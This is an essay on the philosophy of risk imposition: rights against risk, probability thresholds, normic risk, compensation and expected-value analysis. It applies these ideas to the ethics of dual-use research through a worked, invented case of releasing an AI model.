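# When It Is Permissible to Impose Risks on Others: Risk-Benefit Analysis and Dual-Use AI Research

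## Imposing a risk, and why dual-use research raises the question

The ethics of risk imposition is the study of when a person, company or government may expose other people to possible harm. Everyone does this to some extent. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the examples of a driver whose brakes may fail on the way to work and an electric appliance that may short-circuit and start a fire. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) describes someone who makes toast and thereby creates a chance, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills a neighbour. The advantage of toast over bread is also tiny. Hardly anyone thinks that driving or making toast is wrong, but most people would think it wrong to store explosives in a block of flats. A theory of risk imposition has to explain the difference.

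Scientific research raises the same question when its results could help someone do serious harm. A laboratory that publishes a way to make a virus more transmissible, or a company that lets anyone download a capable AI model, puts at risk people who may never hear of the decision. Philosophers developed many of the relevant arguments with traffic, pollution and nuclear power in mind. Dual-use research adds a complication because the harm usually comes through someone else's deliberate act.

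### What "risk" means

The word "risk" has several established meanings, and it is easy to switch between them in the middle of an argument. The entry *Risk* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five and illustrates most of them with smoking. A risk can be an unwanted event that may or may not happen, as when people call lung cancer a risk of smoking. It can be the cause of such an event, as when they call smoking a health risk. It can be a probability, as when they put the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life at about 50%. In professional risk analysis, it is usually an expected harm, which is the event's probability multiplied by a measure of its severity, often the number of deaths. Decision theorists say a decision is made "under risk" when the decision-maker knows the probabilities, and "under uncertainty" when that knowledge is missing or incomplete.

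The expected-harm sense of "risk" is fairly recent. Mathematicians have calculated expectations since the 17th century, but risk analysts began calling the result "the risk" with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear accidents. Some analysts now regard this as the only correct usage. It is convenient because it turns every danger into a single number, but it also counts quite different dangers as the same risk. One chance in 1,000 of a single death and one chance in 100,000 of a hundred deaths both come to 0.001 expected deaths. Perhaps they do deserve the same treatment, but that is a moral claim that a definition should not settle in advance.

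From here on, "risk" means the possibility of a harm, described by its probability and severity. The product of the two is called expected harm, or expected deaths when severity is measured in deaths. This definition stays close to ordinary speech and keeps the two elements that Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, find in all five meanings of the word, which are something undesirable and some lack of knowledge about whether it will occur. Severity is harder to measure than probability. Placani and Broadhead ask how many headaches equal a severed spine, and there is no agreed answer. Counting only deaths avoids that problem but doesn't solve it.

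### Imposing a risk on a third party

Describing a risk only by its probability and severity leaves out who imposes it on whom, which is central to Sven Ove Hansson's account in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). He argues that people take risks, run them or impose them on others, and that it matters morally whether someone who gambles to get rich is risking their own life or another person's. He thinks public disputes about technology often arise because one side is discussing the size of a risk and the other the act of risking. Supporters of nuclear energy stress how small the risks are, while opponents object to risking a calamity at all, however improbable. Supporters use "risk" as a noun and opponents use it as a verb, so each side can be right about its own question without answering the other's.

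A risk imposition is an act that exposes other people to a risk they did not choose. It differs from risk-taking, in which people expose themselves. A third party is someone who faces the risk but neither makes the decision nor takes part in the activity. Endörfer discusses an example from the philosopher Rahul Kumar. Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives under a busy flight path and never flies. He loses an arm when debris falls from an aeroplane. Ten million people like him live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an injury. All ten million are third parties on whom the airlines impose a risk, including those who are never hit.

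The size of an imposed risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. The neighbour in Smith's example might die in a fire even if nobody made toast that morning, so the toast-maker imposes only the additional risk of death that results from making toast. Placani notes that this baseline is hard to fix in general. One test compares the victim's position with what it would have been had the agent not acted, and another compares it with what it was beforehand. Hansson also asks whether a person who "risks" an outcome must make it more probable or need only contribute causally to it. In most everyday cases the two criteria give the same answer. They differ when an attacker uses one developer's AI model but would otherwise have used another just as good, because the developer has then contributed to the attack without making it more likely.

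There is some evidence on how far AI puts third parties at risk, though it is expert opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasons and may then revise. The 272 participants rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They judged AI users and affected stakeholders, a group that includes the general public, to be the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The category of cyberattacks and weapons was among the five most severe risks, and the experts gave it more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years even with pragmatic safeguards in place.

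That last figure needs careful reading because it is an average of personal probabilities, and "catastrophic" covered both a million deaths and a financial loss of $100 billion, which most people would not regard as comparable. The finding about who bears the risk and who controls it depends much less on such thresholds. There, the risk is structured as in Jeb's case, except that some of the vulnerable are users, who take part in the activity and benefit from it.

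### Why theories built for certain outcomes need extending

Moral philosophers have mostly studied acts with known results, such as breaking a promise or killing one person to save five, and left uncertainty to decision theory, the study of rational choice. On this division of labour, ethics covers how good or bad each definite outcome is, and decision theory combines those values with probabilities to determine the right choice, without any further moral input.

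The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this arrangement with two acts. In one, somebody on top of a high building throws a brick at a person below. In the other, somebody throws a brick off the building without first checking whether anyone is there. Both acts may kill, and most people see a moral difference between them, but it is not obvious how to express that difference in a calculation with probabilities.

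A brick aimed at a person is more likely to hit, but the two acts would still differ if they were equally likely to kill. Suppose the first thrower has poor aim and a one-in-ten chance of killing, and the second drops the brick over a pavement where, one time in ten, someone is underneath and dies. The first person is attempting murder, while the second is reckless. The second act is also wrong in its own way, even on the nine occasions when the brick lands on empty pavement.

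A defender of the old division can reply that the outcomes were described too thinly. If the description of an outcome includes the intention behind the act and any infringement of rights, the calculation will reflect the difference. According to the encyclopedia, this still omits the moral significance of taking the risk, which is not a property of any one of the possible outcomes. A determined defender could add "someone took a risk with this person's life" to every outcome. But the values would then include a moral judgement about risk-taking before any probabilities were applied, so decision theory would no longer be handling risk alone. To that extent, the example seems to show that ethics must address risk impositions as such, though it leaves entirely open how.

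Standard moral theories do not easily explain when it is wrong to impose a risk. Kant held that it is wrong to use a person merely as a means. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, asks how a follower of Kant should judge an act with a 1% probability of doing so. Is it as bad as doing so for certain? Is there some probability below which one may stop worrying? Kant's theory was not made to answer these questions. Theories of rights have a similar gap, because a right not to be killed does not settle whether there is also a right not to be put at risk of death.

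Utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total well-being they produce, looks better equipped, but a utilitarian must still choose how to apply it. Hansson describes an engineer who has to decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single very heavy load crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. She leaves it as it is, and the load crosses safely. If only the actual outcome counts, she acted rightly. Few people would accept that verdict, and it could not have guided her when she was deciding. The usual alternative is to judge the act by its expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. She could have used that method before acting, though critics dispute whether its recommendations are always good.

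Hansson says that ethics "still lives in a Newtonian world". He also questions the assumption that judgements about outcomes known with certainty are more secure, and that judgements about risky acts should be derived from them. In many contexts, people have more experience of uncertain prospects than of certain ones, so it would be odd to discard all their judgements about uncertain prospects and derive new ones from cases of certainty. He would adjust each set of judgements in light of the other.

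### Dual-use research

The term "dual use" comes from export control. Hähnel (2024) writes in *Conceptualizing dual use* that it first referred to goods made mainly for civilian purposes that could also serve military ones, and that European Union law still defines it by that contrast. The contrast is a poor moral guide, since a military use can be defensible and a civilian can commit a massacre. Hähnel therefore distinguishes another sense, in which an item is dual-use if people can use it for good or bad purposes. His example is a pattern-recognition algorithm, which might select targets for a weapon or identify cancer cells.

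Taken literally, this covers kitchen knives. Dual-use research, as the term is used from here on, is research whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, says more exactly when such research presents someone with a moral problem. He gives three conditions:

1. An agent must choose whether to pursue a project or policy that is likely to create new scientific knowledge or to spread existing knowledge more widely.
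2. People could use that knowledge in morally desirable and in morally undesirable ways.
3. The risk of misuse is serious enough to make it unclear whether the agent may go ahead.

The third condition excludes knives. It also means that the dual-use problem is a feature of a choice, not of an object, so the same result may pose a problem for one person at one time and for nobody ten years later. Journal editors, funders and governments can also face the problem, including over a result that already exists.

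Douglas's oldest examples are the physicists of the Manhattan Project, some of whom doubted whether they should be working on the atomic bomb. A more recent example is a pair of studies that produced variants of the H5N1 influenza virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, and so perhaps between people. In neuroscience the possible harms are less deadly. Brain imaging might assist abusive interrogation, and work on oxytocin, a hormone involved in trust, might help someone manipulate others covertly. AI models fit the definition only if it is read a little loosely, because a trained model is an artefact rather than a piece of knowledge. But releasing a model spreads the ability to do things that previously took expertise, and Hähnel counts the development of large language models as dual-use research.

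Some scientists have denied that they need to consider how their work is likely to be used. Douglas calls this view scientific isolationism and argues against it by comparing scientific knowledge with other tools. Most people think a firm that sells cleaning chemicals should consider the risk that they will be used to make illegal drugs, even though the firm neither makes the drugs nor wants anyone to. Scientific knowledge is also a tool, so anyone who would treat it differently must explain why. Douglas examines several such explanations and concludes that they support at most a very weak form of isolationism. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, makes a related complaint that debates in bioethics tend to focus on what researchers intended, although harm can arise later as results circulate and other people repurpose them. A developer with excellent intentions may therefore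 still be imposing a risk that they must justify.

### The release case

An example with invented numbers can help compare the criteria that philosophers have proposed. A developer has trained an AI model and must choose a policy for the coming year. The options are open release, where anyone may obtain the model; vetted access, where only users the developer has checked may have it, subject to conditions; and no release. The model would serve 100 million people and prevent some deaths among them. It could also help an attacker carry out one particular attack, which would kill 10,000 people at random out of a world population of 8 billion.

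| | Open release | Vetted access | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths averted among the 100 million served | 400 | 320 | 0 |
| Chance of the attack | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Deaths if the attack happens | 10,000 | 10,000 | – |
| Expected deaths from the attack | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The expected deaths in the last row are the product of the two rows above it: 1% of 10,000 is 100, and 0.1% of 10,000 is 10. Neither figure is a forecast, because under open release there is a 99% chance that the attack does not happen and a 1% chance that it kills 10,000 people.

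For a person among the 100 million whom the model serves, open release lowers the chance of dying that year by 4 in a million on average, and vetted access lowers it by 3.2 in a million. Everyone on Earth faces the same risk of dying in the attack, which is one in 80 million under open release and one in 800 million under vetted access. The 7.9 billion people whom the model does not serve bear that risk and receive none of the benefit, and they would make up about 9,875 of the 10,000 dead if the attack came.

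The case is simplified. It counts only deaths, not any money, convenience or scientific progress the model might bring, and it treats the probabilities as known. It also assumes that there would be no attack without the release, which implies that the attacker could not get equivalent help elsewhere.

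## Whether people have a right not to be put at risk

In the release case, open release exposes everyone on Earth to a one-in-80-million risk of dying in the attack that year. The developer owes them a justification only if they have some claim against being exposed to this risk.

### Nozick's question and the paralysis problem

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it also violates a person's rights. The simplest answer is that any probability is enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, if A has a right that B not bring about some outcome, then A also has a right that B do nothing that increases the probability of that outcome at all.

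Suppose B violates A's right not to be killed whenever he raises her chance of dying. Then he violates it by driving a car in the town where she lives, because this slightly increases that chance. He also violates the rights of everyone else in town, and they violate his when they drive. Even making toast violates the neighbours' rights, because it could start a fire. Hardly anyone could do anything without violating somebody's rights, so philosophers call this the paralysis problem. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm 2016) concludes that the problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the morally relevant threshold lies.

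A strict right not to be put at risk would forbid open release, because a risk of one in 80 million is more than zero. It would also forbid vetted access, even though that reduces the risk tenfold, to one in 800 million. But it would forbid driving to work as well, so this result is hardly specific to AI.

One could respond by giving up the right against risk and keeping only the right against harm. Smith uses a case of Russian roulette to show the drawback of this response. A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at someone who is asleep and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire and the sleeper never finds out. Smith thinks this has the marks of a rights infringement, even though the sleeper suffers no injury or fear. No amount of enjoyment could justify it, a bystander could use even extreme force to stop it, and the state could punish the man severely.

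### What is wrong with a risk that never turns into harm

The roulette case is an example of what philosophers call a pure risk. Rowe (2021), in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, uses the term for a risk that does not lead to the harm it threatens and that the potential victim does not know about. The case is a useful test because any explanation of how the gunman wronged the sleeper must identify something wrong with the risk itself.

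Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that being put at risk is itself a harm. She distinguishes "risk-harms" from "outcome-harms", and someone can suffer a risk-harm even if the outcome never occurs. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, adapts one of her examples, in which an airline lets a full plane take off with technical defects. Each passenger is more likely to die in a crash, and it makes sense to say that the airline has already made them worse off, even if the plane lands safely. If so, the right not to be put at risk is an application of the right not to be harmed.

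The main objection comes from the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, whose argument Steigleder reconstructs. Suppose experience shows that a certain dose of a toxin makes 25% of exposed workers seriously ill, and that the workers who fall ill are exactly those with certain bodily characteristics that nobody can yet detect. The 25% figure is true of the group, and people apply it to individuals only because they don't know who is susceptible. A worker who lacks the characteristics has lost nothing by being exposed.

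Steigleder replies that many toxins don't work like this. A dose may leave hidden changes in everyone, so that fewer further events would trigger the disease, and then each worker is worse off. This seems right, but it doesn't apply to the sleeper, whose body the gunman left unchanged. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, denies that being at risk is in itself bad for a person, whether by frustrating their preferences or by setting back their autonomy. Maheshwari accepts that being at risk has harmful consequences in a narrow range of cases, as it might for someone who falls ill from worry. A one-in-80-million risk would rarely have such consequences unless news of the release frightened people out of proportion to the danger.

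Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that imposing a risk on someone causes a less material kind of loss, the loss of safe options. He thinks that a pedestrian whom a drunk driver narrowly misses can truly say that the driver wronged her, even if she was neither hurt nor upset. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, he holds that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options. He compares imposing a risk to laying traps around someone. The person may never step in one or know they are there, but has fewer safe places to walk. In another of his examples, every red car of a certain model explodes in use and the blue ones do not. A buyer who has never heard of the defect has still lost the option of safely driving a red one.

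Critics have doubted that lost options are what matters. On Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, one reviewer of the article points out that once the hammer has fallen on an empty chamber, the victim has the same options as before. A second contributor there compares two ways of threatening a man in a chair. A gun that will kill him only if he sits still removes one option, while a device that will kill him if he moves removes all the others. If we count lost options, the device is far worse. But if the man intends to stay in the chair and the gunman intends to shoot, the gun is surely the more serious wrong. Steigleder adds that workmen who dig holes in a pavement close off routes, but infringe nobody's rights as long as the holes are visible and fenced. Traps are objectionable because they are dangerous, so the danger seems to explain why the lost options matter, not the other way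 round.

Oberdiek concedes that some risks do not meaningfully reduce autonomy. A trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who lives and works in a city. The risk from open release is probably more like that trap than like one on the person's doorstep. The risk of an attack that kills at random makes every choice very slightly less safe, but it is hard to name an option that it takes away from anyone.

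In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at Google's self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to be "part of their beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) accept her complaint in *Dominating Risk Impositions*. The companies had moved their trials to Arizona from states with stricter rules, and residents had no formal part in the decision. Maheshwari and Nyholm locate the wrong in the relationship between the companies and the residents, because the companies could decide at will, and with impunity, how safe other people's streets would be.

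Republican political philosophers call this kind of power domination. Their standard example is an enslaved person whose kind master never interferes but could do so whenever he liked. They think this person is unfree, however unlikely interference may be. The idea fits the roulette case well, since the gunman made the sleeper's survival depend on his own whim. But it also seems to cover far too many acts, such as throwing a frisbee in a park, which puts bystanders at slight risk without their consent. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such acts may involve a little domination, which counts against them, but that their benefits usually outweigh it. They also accept that domination cannot explain every wrongful risk. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping dog, for example, is wrong for some reason other than a loss of political freedom.

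A developer who decides alone whether to release a model has this sort of power over people who cannot easily escape the consequences. But those people's complaint has little to do with the figure of one in 80 million. They could make the same complaint about vetted access, or about a developer who withholds the model this year but remains free to release it next year, since republicans object to having such power as well as to using it. Domination is therefore a better reason for putting checks on the developer than for preferring one release policy to another.

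Steigleder has a simpler explanation of why risks can infringe rights. Two men find a pistol on a table and don't know whether it is loaded. One aims it at the other and pulls the trigger, but the pistol turns out to be empty. The other man was never in danger, but the first should not have pulled the trigger, because a reasonable person would have had to assume that the gun might be loaded. If others have a duty not to kill someone, they cannot be free to gamble with that person's life for no good reason. Steigleder concludes that a right not to be harmed implies a right not to be exposed to the risk of that harm without sufficient reason. This accounts for the sleeper's complaint without identifying something he lost. It leaves "sufficient reason" undefined, and most attempts to repair the strict right are attempts to define it.

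### A threshold of probability

An obvious fix is to limit the right to risks above a certain probability. Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver carries a one-in-six chance of death and toast perhaps one in billions, so the threshold could fall anywhere between them. Nozick doubted that a believer in rights could set one. In the tradition he had in mind, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If no certain harm is too small to count, it is unclear why a probability of harm should be. This argument isn't conclusive, because someone could hold that trivial harms matter but trivial probabilities do not. They would still have to justify a particular threshold, and Holm finds no account that does so.

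Smith shows that any threshold creates a problem. He uses one in 500,000 purely as an illustration. The gunman now chooses at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. The sleeper's chance of dying falls to one in 600,000, so the gunman infringes no right against risk. Yet it would still be legitimate to stop him by force, and his enjoyment would still be no excuse.

A threshold also gives people a reason to spread a risk across more people. In an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, a landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a one-in-1,000 chance of injury, or in a river, which gives each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. Only the neighbour's risk is above the threshold, so the threshold favours the river, even though the chance that at least one person downstream is injured is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000,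 or about 63%, if the million risks are independent.

The release case is an extreme version of the river case. Each person's risk of one in 80 million is 160 times smaller than the threshold of one in 500,000, so open release would infringe nobody's right against risk. This would be true even if the attack were certain, because ten thousand random deaths among 8 billion people give each person a one-in-800,000 chance of dying, which is still below the threshold. Those who died could complain of the harm itself, but a right against risk is supposed to give people a complaint while they are still alive.

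Lowering the threshold to one in 100 million would forbid open release and still permit making toast, but it would also forbid airlines from flying over Jeb, the Amish farmer. His one-in-a-million risk of injury, spread over a life of 80 years, comes to one in 80 million a year, which is above the threshold. Anyone who relies on a threshold to forbid open release must therefore forbid the flights too, or find some other difference between the two.

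### Normal and abnormal outcomes

McCarthy, following a suggestion by Judith Jarvis Thomson, proposes that the gunman's act is worse than making toast because the gunman intends to impose a risk, while the toast-maker merely foresees one. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and who is offered a slice of toast by a third party if he plays Russian roulette on his neighbour with many revolvers. This man wants only the toast and merely foresees the risk, but his act is hardly any better than the gunman's.

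Smith proposes another way to measure risk, by how much special explanation an outcome would need. If the gun kills the sleeper, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber, just as some set of numbers has to win the lottery. This remains true however many revolvers there are. If toast kills the neighbour, the death does need one, such as faulty wiring, something flammable beside the toaster and a householder who slept through the fire. Smith calls this kind of risk "normic": the less abnormal a harm would be as a result of an act, the higher the act's normic risk. He holds that people have a right that others not impose a high normic risk on them, but he considers probability an equally legitimate measure of risk for other purposes.

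Spreading a danger over many people cannot reduce its normic risk. If someone's death would be a normal result of an act, then in some normal course of events a particular person dies, and that person is at high normic risk. So if injuries downstream would need no special explanation, the landowner who uses the river infringes a million rights rather than none.

The test's result is harder to accept if there are high fences along the river and penalties for trespassing. Any injury would then call for an explanation, because the person would have had to get past the fences, so the normic risk to each person is low. With enough people downstream, the chance that somebody is injured could still be 63%. Smith accepts that dumping the chemical in the river might then infringe no rights and be preferable to using the pond. He suggests that anyone who disagrees should appeal to something other than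 rights. This concedes a lot, because anyone making policy for millions of people has good reason to care about a probable death, even one that would take an unusual explanation.

For open release, this test depends on whether the attack would need a special explanation, not on the figure of one in 80 million. Someone who sees would-be attackers as a normal part of the world may say that a model anyone can obtain will naturally reach one of them. Since the victims are random, all 8 billion people would then be at high normic risk. Someone else may say that a massacre always needs explaining, because the killer must have had a motive, obtained materials and gone unnoticed by the police. Smith acknowledges that the assessment can depend on how much the description of the act includes. Vetted access is an easier case because the vetting works like the fence. If an attacker got the model, people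 would ask how he had passed the checks.

### Risks to freedom and risks to well-being

Steigleder thinks the search for a single cut-off neglects the person who acts. People have a right not to be exposed to risk without sufficient reason, but they also have a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. A general ban on imposing risks would give the rights of those at risk priority over the rights of those who act, although these are often the same people at different times. He therefore distinguishes risks to freedom (F-risks) from risks to well-being (W-risks). F-risks are generally permissible because banning them would restrict people too much, while W-risks are generally impermissible.

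Some F-risks involve only modest harm. A woman may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she is careful and can afford to replace it, but not if it is a first edition with a dedication to the owner's grandfather. Other F-risks could kill someone, but the person imposing them can control them well enough to be sufficiently certain that no one will die. Steigleder puts driving in this group because traffic rules make it possible in principle to drive so carefully that no pedestrian who also follows the rules is harmed. A driver who does not take that care imposes a W-risk.

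Steigleder admits that the driving example is controversial. Drivers injure and kill many pedestrians each year, and even a careful driver's tyre may burst. If "sufficiently certain" means the remaining chance of an accident is small enough, then he needs a threshold after all. His division is still useful, because the threshold applies only once the driver has taken proper precautions and only where the danger is to individuals.

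A risk with catastrophic potential is always a W-risk for Steigleder, even if it appears controllable. An attack that kills 10,000 people surely qualifies, so both open release and vetted access are generally impermissible, however small each person's share of the risk. He allows three kinds of exception:

1. The people affected agree to the risk.
2. In an emergency, imposing the risk protects more important rights.
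3. The risk is an unavoidable part of a social practice that protects everyone exposed to it from greater risks.

The developer cannot obtain the agreement of 8 billion people, and a year-long policy is not an emergency measure. Steigleder uses the exception for social practices to defend market economies and criminal courts, which sometimes ruin or imprison innocent people but make everyone's rights more secure. In the release case, the model does nothing for 7.9 billion of the people at risk, so that exception doesn't apply either. It might apply to a model that benefited everyone.

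### Compensation and repair

Another proposal is to let people impose risks as long as they pay compensation. Holm describes a version on which rights are not absolute, but every infringement creates a duty to compensate. People may drive, for example, if they compensate others for the damage they cause. This seems to work best for property. Steigleder thinks full compensation is realistic only for property, and not even for all property. He also requires the person who imposed the risk to pay.

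The proposal fails when people die, because nobody can compensate the dead. A payment to the family makes up for some of the family's losses, but not for the victim's. After a catastrophe, whoever caused it may also not have enough money to pay. If an attack killed 10,000 people, the claims could easily exceed everything the developer owned, so the developer would be least able to keep its promise to pay after the worst attacks.

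McCarthy's alternative is to make people liable for imposing the risk, whether or not harm follows. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend this as a promising account of the moral basis of liability for negligence. Its advantage is that the people who may die are compensated while they are alive. If $10 were a fair price for a one-in-a-million risk of death, the developer would owe each person 12.5 cents for the risk from open release, or $1 billion in all. But delivering these payments to everyone on Earth would probably cost far more than the payments themselves.

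The law does not generally recognize a right not to be put at risk. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, cite courts and scholars who treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. These include Finkelstein, even though she believes that risk is a harm. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, would keep mere statistical risk outside both tort and criminal law, at least if those areas of law require harm. Adar and Perry think current law is unfair because people who are wrongfully endangered can only hope that nothing happens. They would allow courts to award damages for the risk or to forbid the conduct beforehand. But Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that people can accept compensation and still be at the mercy of whoever put them at risk.

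If money cannot make up for some harms, a principle might forbid risking those harms at all. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm (2018) seeks a constraint strict enough to prevent catastrophes like those of the past without halting desirable progress. She considers two versions of what she calls the Reparability Principle. One makes it wrong to risk a harm that is irreparable in principle, meaning the permanent loss of a whole kind of thing, such as, presumably, a species. The other makes it wrong to risk a harm that people could repair in principle but not realistically. Either version can guide a decision when nobody knows the probabilities, which is an advantage with new technologies.

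It is hard to decide what counts as irreparable. Every death is irreparable for the person who dies, and if that were enough, the principle would forbid driving and the paralysis problem would return. Hayenhjelm's emphasis on kinds avoids this, but the deaths of 10,000 people out of 8 billion are not the loss of a kind. The version about realistic repair fits the attack better if the question is whether hospitals and public institutions could recover, but the release case doesn't specify whether they could. Each person's risk of one in 80 million makes no difference on either version. Both would also forbid imposing a one-in-a-trillion chance of an irreparable loss, and few people would accept such a principle without some limit on how remote the possibility may be.

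### A right that reasons can override

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson suggests that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to the risk of harm to their health or property through the actions of others. A prima facie right holds unless there is sufficient reason to override it. Social life would be impossible if this right were not overridden quite often, and Hansson calls the problem of determining when it is overridden the exemption problem.

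McCarthy defends a similar view by arguing that rights in general can be outweighed. Someone who has suddenly fallen ill may take a life-saving drug from another person's large supply if there is no time to ask. Taking it infringes the owner's right but is still permissible. McCarthy thinks that imposing any risk, however small, likewise infringes a right, but that a strong enough reason can make it permissible. This view handles the chemical case well, because using the river infringes a million rights and using the pond infringes one.

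The drug saved a life, though, while toast is only a small pleasure. If a wish for toast can override the neighbours' rights, those rights seem to count for very little, which Smith finds jarring. Philosophers call this the cheapening of rights. McCarthy could answer that a one-in-billions risk infringes the right only to a tiny degree, so a tiny reason is enough to justify it. That is plausible, but if the weight of each infringement is simply the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity, the right adds nothing to a calculation of expected harm.

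Even a defeasible right with little weight can place the burden of justification on the person who imposes the risk. Steigleder's reason for placing it there is that the agent can decide whether to act, while the people affected are simply exposed to the result. The right also allows for conditions on imposing risk that have nothing to do with probability. Hansson's own solution to the exemption problem requires the risk to be part of a fair exchange of risks and benefits that works to the exposed person's advantage. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that neither the exchange nor the individual act may involve domination.

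Under open release, a one-in-80-million risk engages the prima facie right of every person on Earth, so the developer needs a reason that overrides all 8 billion of these rights. Whether averting 400 expected deaths is such a reason depends on how much a small infringement weighs. If each infringement counted as a millionth of a death on top of the expected harm, together they would add the equivalent of 8,000 deaths and outweigh the benefit, but at a billionth of a death each they would add only 8. A prima facie right does not determine which weight is correct.

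## How risks and benefits are weighed

A reason is usually considered strong enough to override people's right not to be put at risk if the benefits of the act outweigh the risk. Shrader-Frechette writes in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* that this kind of weighing is very likely the most widely used economic method in the United States for judging technological projects, from a natural gas plant to a yellow dye in margarine. The analyst identifies a policy's risks, costs and benefits and converts them all into dollars so that they can be combined into a single total.

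### The calculation step by step

Douglas (2013), in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, applies the same method to research that people could misuse. His procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the possible outcomes of each available action.
2. Combine the outcomes into possible states of the world.
3. Estimate the value and the probability of each state.
4. Calculate the expected value of each action.
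5. Choose the action with the highest expected value.

In his example, a scientist is deciding whether to find out how a flu virus could be made to spread through the air between people. The project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000. If she abandons it, neither will happen. Going ahead could lead to four states of the world:

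| State | Probability | Lives saved minus lives lost | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 0.475 | 5,000 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 0.025 | –100,000 | –2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | 0.025 | –95,000 | –2,375 |
| Neither | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to –2,500, which is worse than the zero she gets by abandoning the project. Under this procedure she should therefore abandon it, even though the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack.

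Subtracting 5% of 100,000 from 50% of 5,000 gives the same answer as listing the four states, but only if the outcomes don't affect each other. If the vaccine would also protect everyone the attackers tried to infect, the third state would be worth 5,000 instead of –95,000, and the total would rise from –2,500 to zero.

In the release case, open release has a 99% chance of averting 400 deaths with no attack. It has a 1% chance of averting 400 deaths but causing 10,000 deaths through an attack, a net loss of 9,600 lives. Its expected value is 0.99 × 400 − 0.01 × 9,600 = 300 lives saved. The same calculation gives 310 for vetted access and zero for no release.

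### Two rules that are easy to confuse

Douglas's fifth step is stricter than what people usually mean when they say that the benefits outweigh the risks. Van de Poel states the two ideas separately. Under the looser one, which can be called the net-benefit rule, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits of exposing people to it outweigh the total risks. Hansson regards this as the traditional criterion in risk analysis. The stricter best-option rule also requires that no other activity that can attain the same ends has a higher expected value.

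Open release passes the net-benefit rule because it averts 400 deaths and causes 100, for a net of 300 lives saved. It fails the best-option rule because vetted access saves a net 310. The verdicts differ because the net-benefit rule compares open release only with doing nothing, while the best-option rule also compares it with vetted access. Open release averts 80 more deaths than vetted access but causes 90 more.

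The difference between the rules is clearer if vetted access averts more deaths, say 399. Open release would still have a net benefit of 300, so the developer could truthfully say that its benefits outweighed its risks. But compared with vetted access, it would cause 90 more expected deaths and avert only one more. A favourable balance does not justify a risk that a safer option would avoid with little loss of benefit.

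With the original figures, the choice is closer and depends on the chance of an attack. If p is that chance under open release, and vetting always makes an attack ten times less likely, open release is worth 400 – 10,000p and vetted access is worth 320 – 1,000p. The benefits of open release outweigh its risks if p is below 4%, but it is better than vetted access only if p is below about 0.89%.

One might object that the best-option rule is too demanding. Someone who drives carefully to visit a friend hardly wrongs pedestrians, even if taking the train would have been slightly better overall. Under a more lenient rule, imposing a risk would be wrong only when a safer option would sacrifice little of the benefit. This would rule out open release in the version with 399 deaths averted. It is less clear that it would rule out open release in the original case, where choosing vetted access means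 failing to avert 80 deaths in order to prevent 90 others.

### No more risk than necessary

Research ethics has long separated the question of whether risks have been minimised from the question of whether the benefits justify them. In the United States, eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* requires an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on human subjects, to consider both. The researchers must have minimised the risks by using procedures that are consistent with sound research design and "do not unnecessarily expose subjects to risk". The remaining risks must also be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the research is expected to produce.

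A study can easily meet the second requirement and still fail the first. CHOP's *Minimizing Risk*, guidance from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, notes that even a study with only minimal risk may carry more risk than necessary, for instance because the researchers keep names in a database that doesn't need them. The researchers should remove the names even if the study's benefits far outweigh the small risk of a leak.

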